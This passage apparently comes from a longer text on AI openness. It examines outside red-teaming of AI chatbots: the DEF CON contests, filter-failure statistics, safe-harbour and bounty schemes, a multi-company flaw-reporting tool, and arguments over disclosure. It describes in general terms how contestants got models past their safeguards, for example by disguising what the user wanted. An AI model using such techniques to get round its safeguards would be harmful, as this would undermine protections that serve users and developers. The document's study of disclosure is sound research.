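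The companies begin their letter by citing the "early open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, but they are supporting something narrower than those hackers wanted. People who shared code on principle at that time called it free software, and their best-known organisation, Stallman's foundation, would not call most of today's open-weight models free. The companies ask governments to invest in shared datasets and computing power, but they don't ask the letter's signatories to publish their training data.

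Many of them also make money from open weights. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run any model. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. The Decoder notes that many of the letter's backers want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies were preparing to go public and had their own reasons to want fewer cheap rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money.

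Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, had criticised this kind of openness three years earlier. She wrote *Open (For Business)* (2023) with Sarah Myers West and David Widder, who had interviewed the deepfake developers. The three accepted that open models can be more transparent and easier to reuse, but argued that openness alone does not spread power. A few large companies still control the computing, data and paid labour that go into a leading model. These companies benefit when outsiders build on their software and improve it for free, and they can also use the word "open" to argue against regulation.

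Supporters of open weights reply that releasing a model's weights changes the market even if a large company trained the model. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, keep its patients' data private and move to another supplier if prices rise. Many cloud companies can offer the same model, so they have to compete. Some defenders of open weights have no product to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

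Both sides have a point because they mean different kinds of independence. With a model's weights, people can leave its supplier, but the weights alone don't enable them to build the next model, and a company that releases its weights this year can stop next year. Even EleutherAI depended on donated computing. Google lent it the chips for GPT-J, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied them for GPT-NeoX-20B. Both companies later signed the letter.

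The materials that volunteers and companies publish alongside a model's weights are a better guide to their motives than their statements about openness. Training text and intermediate versions of a model are of little use to someone who only wants to run it, but they help outsiders check it or build their own. EleutherAI published both, whereas none of the releases in Mozilla's review came with even an adequate description of its training data.

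## Outside researchers reporting flaws in AI systems

Most people use AI through a company's website or app, where outsiders can't inspect the weights or training data, but anyone can test a model by asking it questions and studying the answers. Security researchers have long tested other people's software in much this way, and many now test AI too. Their distrust of companies' assurances helps them do this work.

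### The contest at DEF CON

In August 2023, about 2,500 people queued at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, to try to make chatbots misbehave, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. Security professionals call this red-teaming, after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), an official White House account, called it the first public event of its kind for language models.

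Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight developers who supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took part in fifty-minute sessions. They chose from 21 challenges, including getting a model to claim to be a licensed therapist or legal adviser.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary of more than 17,000 conversations. The methods that worked best were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. For example, a model might agree with a false statement if the user sounded sure of it, so people who are mistaken can mislead a chatbot without meaning to. When users were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone and did not push them towards more extreme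 views.

Judges accepted 76% of submitted attempts to get chatbots to produce faulty maths, 61% of those for geographic misinformation and 45% of those for legal misinformation, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. These figures don't show how often chatbots are wrong, because contestants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded.

Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) described hackers as staying ahead of developers' efforts to stop them. The hacking contest was poor evidence for that because it tested the models only once. The data also did not identify which developer's model had produced an answer, even though some developers had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete products with extra safeguards.

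### One bad answer is not a flaw

The organisers changed the format in 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 hackers tested a single system, the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo with a filter meant to block harmful requests. The organisers wrote documentation that deliberately overpromised, and offered money to anyone who could show that the system fell short of it. The hackers submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400.

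Most of the early reports consisted of one prompt and one bad answer. A language model's answers vary, so the judges had to separate bad luck from a systematic fault. Suppose the documentation states that the filter misses 1% of harmful requests. If that is true, someone who sends 100 such requests still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The developer therefore learns very little from one success. Ten successes would happen by chance less than once in a million such trials, so they would be strong evidence that the claim was false. This reasoning works only if testers report their failures too, and the contest's software recorded every prompt and answer.

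To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Contestants then submitted many single prompts that disguised what the user wanted, and the judges stopped paying for that type at the end of the first day. One security engineer was annoyed by the early rejections and again by this change, but he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350.

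Another contestant, who had a background in policy research, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, although its documentation could be read as supporting that use. The judges changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. While reading the reports, they also noticed that they had mistakenly set up the filter to ask the model to refuse a harmful request, which is weaker than blocking the answer outright.

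### The hackers' own criticism

Sven Cattell led the AI Village, the part of the conference that hosted both contests. He criticizes the whole approach in DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* for its 2024 conference, under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". He argues that the public can't properly test a model when its developer hasn't clearly stated what the model is for. Ready-made tests check for known problems, and even the largest company can't write enough of them to cover every use.

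Cattell wants permanent disclosure programmes, in which outsiders report flaws with statistical evidence and developers use the reports to improve their tests. He writes that the aim is to make any break "expensive and short lived", and he does not expect anyone to make a model unbreakable. The next contest, AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, followed from this criticism and offers bounties for finding errors or gaps in the tests that developers use to judge their models.

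His objection to one-off events is a good one, because they don't oblige anyone to fix the flaws that participants find. Getting developers to state what a general-purpose model is for will be harder, since they sell it as able to do almost anything.

People in the field also disagree about what red-teaming is. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public events. One cybersecurity practitioner said that security people get "really salty" when others apply the term to tests of fairness or transparency. Another thought the point of his job was to tell companies that they needed a risk assessment, not to attack models. The paper adds that these public events let people test finished systems but give them no say in how companies build those systems. Hackers who want to change the technology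 they depend on would probably make the same complaint.

### Bans, lawsuits and a safe harbour

Contestants at DEF CON had the developers' permission, but someone who runs the same tests at home may well be breaking the company's terms of service, which usually forbid getting round a model's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the company can close the tester's account and might also sue. In the United States it could try to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting round technical locks on copyrighted works. Hackers already knew Section 1201 from the fight over DeCSS, the program that unlocked DVDs.

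Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but they did describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, a co-author. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning during an investigation into whether its image generator copied existing work. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars.

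The evidence that such risks deter other researchers is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations with colleagues. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, these were people who had chosen to do the research anyway. The conversations probably understate the problem, since they left out anyone who gave up. Many researchers tested Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account that anyone could close.

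The proposed remedy is a pair of promises from each company:

- Legal safe harbour: the company will treat good-faith testing as authorised, waive any terms that forbid it, and not sue.
- Technical safe harbour: it will try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer an appeal, and reinstate anyone it has wrongly suspended.

In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. These duties come almost unchanged from software security, so most hackers who practise coordinated disclosure should accept them.

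Choosing who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith is harder. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, even for ordinary security research. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profits vouch for testers in advance, or having an independent body review suspensions afterwards. Independent review would suit hackers better, because they would be judged on what they did and wouldn't need to find an institution first.

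A company's promise can't protect researchers from prosecution. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging people for good-faith security research, but its definition covers security flaws, and a chatbot's racist answers may not count as one. Generating certain images is also a crime in some places, even to test whether a model will produce them.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. However, the new wording referred to "academic" safety research, so it is unclear whether it covers independent hackers. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

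In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for companies, announced standard terms called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them agrees to exempt good-faith AI research from its terms of service and to take no legal action over it. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, and only while its programme is active, so a tester who finds the same weakness in five companies' models needs a promise from each.

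### The copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides who may bypass digital locks despite Section 1201. In 2024 supporters asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, meaning tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. Shayne Longpre and a representative of HackerOne spoke at the hearing, as did the organisation that licenses the DVD encryption broken by DeCSS.

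In its final rule, the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) reported that opponents called the requested exemption premature and so broad that it could cover Blu-ray players. The Commerce Department's NTIA thought Section 1201 did not apply to most of the research but might apply to certain prompts. It supported an exemption because academics had described how the law discouraged them.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the Copyright Office's advice. The office accepted that the research mattered but found that the obstacles to it came from companies' control over their own platforms. An exemption from Section 1201 would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The existing exemption for security research continued without opposition.

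The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the Office's reasoning helps researchers somewhat. If Section 1201 doesn't cover common testing methods, a company can't credibly use it to threaten people who stick to those methods. Researchers may still face risk if they use other methods, or under other anti-hacking laws. The Librarian urged Congress to look at the wider question.

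### What bounties do to the work

A bug bounty pays people for the flaws they report, whereas a safe harbour only removes a penalty. Singh and colleagues write that bounties became standard practice in the early 2010s at companies such as Google and Facebook. Before that, most companies were more likely to threaten hackers than to reward them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed extending bounties to bias and safety problems in AI.

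A bounty programme pays only for what the company decides to include. Google, for example, distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme, and it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A hacker who needs the money has a reason to ignore a serious problem that nobody will pay for.

Singh and colleagues draw on research by Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens, who found that bounties turned independent hackers into a workforce without job security. Platforms such as Bugcrowd, which handled reports at the 2024 contest, rank hackers by their past success and give those with better records access to more programmes. McGregor and colleagues thought such a ranking would have spared them many poor reports. Ranking hackers this way resembles the hacker principle of judging people by their work, except that companies decide which work counts. The rush for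 $50 prizes at DEF CON shows that payment can quickly change what people look for, even if they came mainly for fun.

Bounties can also affect how long a researcher stays quiet. If a company pays only researchers who wait for its permission to publish, it can delay publication for as long as it likes. Researchers could still refuse the money, but those who accepted it would lose the right to publish at a deadline, which had helped make embargoes acceptable to hackers.

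### One report for several companies

Researchers who want no payment may still struggle to find the right place to report a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting channels and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The table shows how five of the twelve channels differ.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports? | Allows public disclosure? |
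|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes |

The differences matter most when a weakness affects several companies' models. The finder has to fill in a separate form for each company, because there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors. FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool meant to solve this problem. It works as follows:

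1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the reporter to the proper authorities and accepts no report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
3. Otherwise the reporter completes six required fields and as many of the relevant optional ones as they like. Developers want to know the exact version of the model and how the reporter reached it, since the same model may behave differently inside another company's product.
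4. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. By default it keeps no copy.
5. The reporter can download the report, or choose developers, coordinators and public databases from a list and send it to all of them at once.

FLARE-AI lets reporters choose who receives a report and doesn't require them to give a name, which should appeal to people who distrust a central authority. Several recipients helped design the tool and have agreed to connect their systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Reporting a flaw to ten companies increases the chance that one of them will reveal it early, as happened among Linux companies before they had a common publication date.

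### Does publication help defenders as much?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that this was generally true of AI research. They noted that both sides in the dispute over GPT-2 borrowed their arguments from software security, and they offered a way to check whether those arguments apply to AI research. Their analysis covers only misuse and leaves aside the other benefits of open science.

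Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have found the information anyway. If so, publishing it does little extra harm. This is often true of software flaws, which are plentiful and usually easier to find than scientific discoveries. They reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same research. If every team reasoned that way, nobody would hold anything back, so Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

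Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Anil Madhavapeddy's AI agents turned a rough hint about a software flaw into a working attack, so less skilled people can now use what others publish. But attackers with good AI models can also find more flaws without relying on published findings, which makes publication matter less. For chatbots, the 2023 contest suggests that people will find many weaknesses through ordinary conversation. There is more reason to keep a weakness quiet if finding it takes a lot of expert work or computing.

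They also ask whether a fix exists. Programmers can often remove a software flaw completely with a patch written within weeks. Voice fraud is harder to fix. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. A detector might help, but it could mean monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real people as fake.

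Matt Blaze, who had found the weakness in the Clipper chip, caused a similar dispute in 2003 when he published a flaw in locks that share a master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Software researchers' habit of publishing flaws was poorly suited to locks, which nobody could update remotely. The only complete remedy was to replace them, building by building.

A developer can lower the failure rate of a model's safeguards by training the model to refuse more requests or by adding a better filter, but a differently worded request may still succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, concluded that AI safety and security will never be "solved".

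A fix for a hosted model can reach users faster than a fix for ordinary software, because the company can change its own service for everyone at once without waiting for users to install an update. But the change doesn't fix a rival's model with the same weakness or weights that people have already downloaded.

| Question | Typical software bug | Weakness in a hosted model's safeguards | Imitating a voice to commit fraud |
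|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often, if ordinary conversation reveals it | They know the idea, but may lack the tools |
| Is there a complete fix? | Usually | Seldom | No |
| How fast does the fix spread? | Quickly where updates are automatic | At once on that service, but not to other models | Slowly, as people change their habits |

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research that produces new tools that could be misused, such as a better voice imitator, and their argument is strongest against publishing that kind of work. It is weaker against reporting flaws in a model, because the developer can act on the report and customers need to know which safeguards they can rely on. The legal-advice report at DEF CON helped users even though the judges changed only the documentation.

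The argument does affect what a researcher should publish at the deadline. By then the model's developer may have only reduced the failure rate, and the same prompts may still work on other companies' systems. The researcher could publish which models fail, how often and on what kind of task, but withhold the prompts until new tests show that they no longer work. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could check the prompts privately, so the public wouldn't have to take the researcher's or the company's word.
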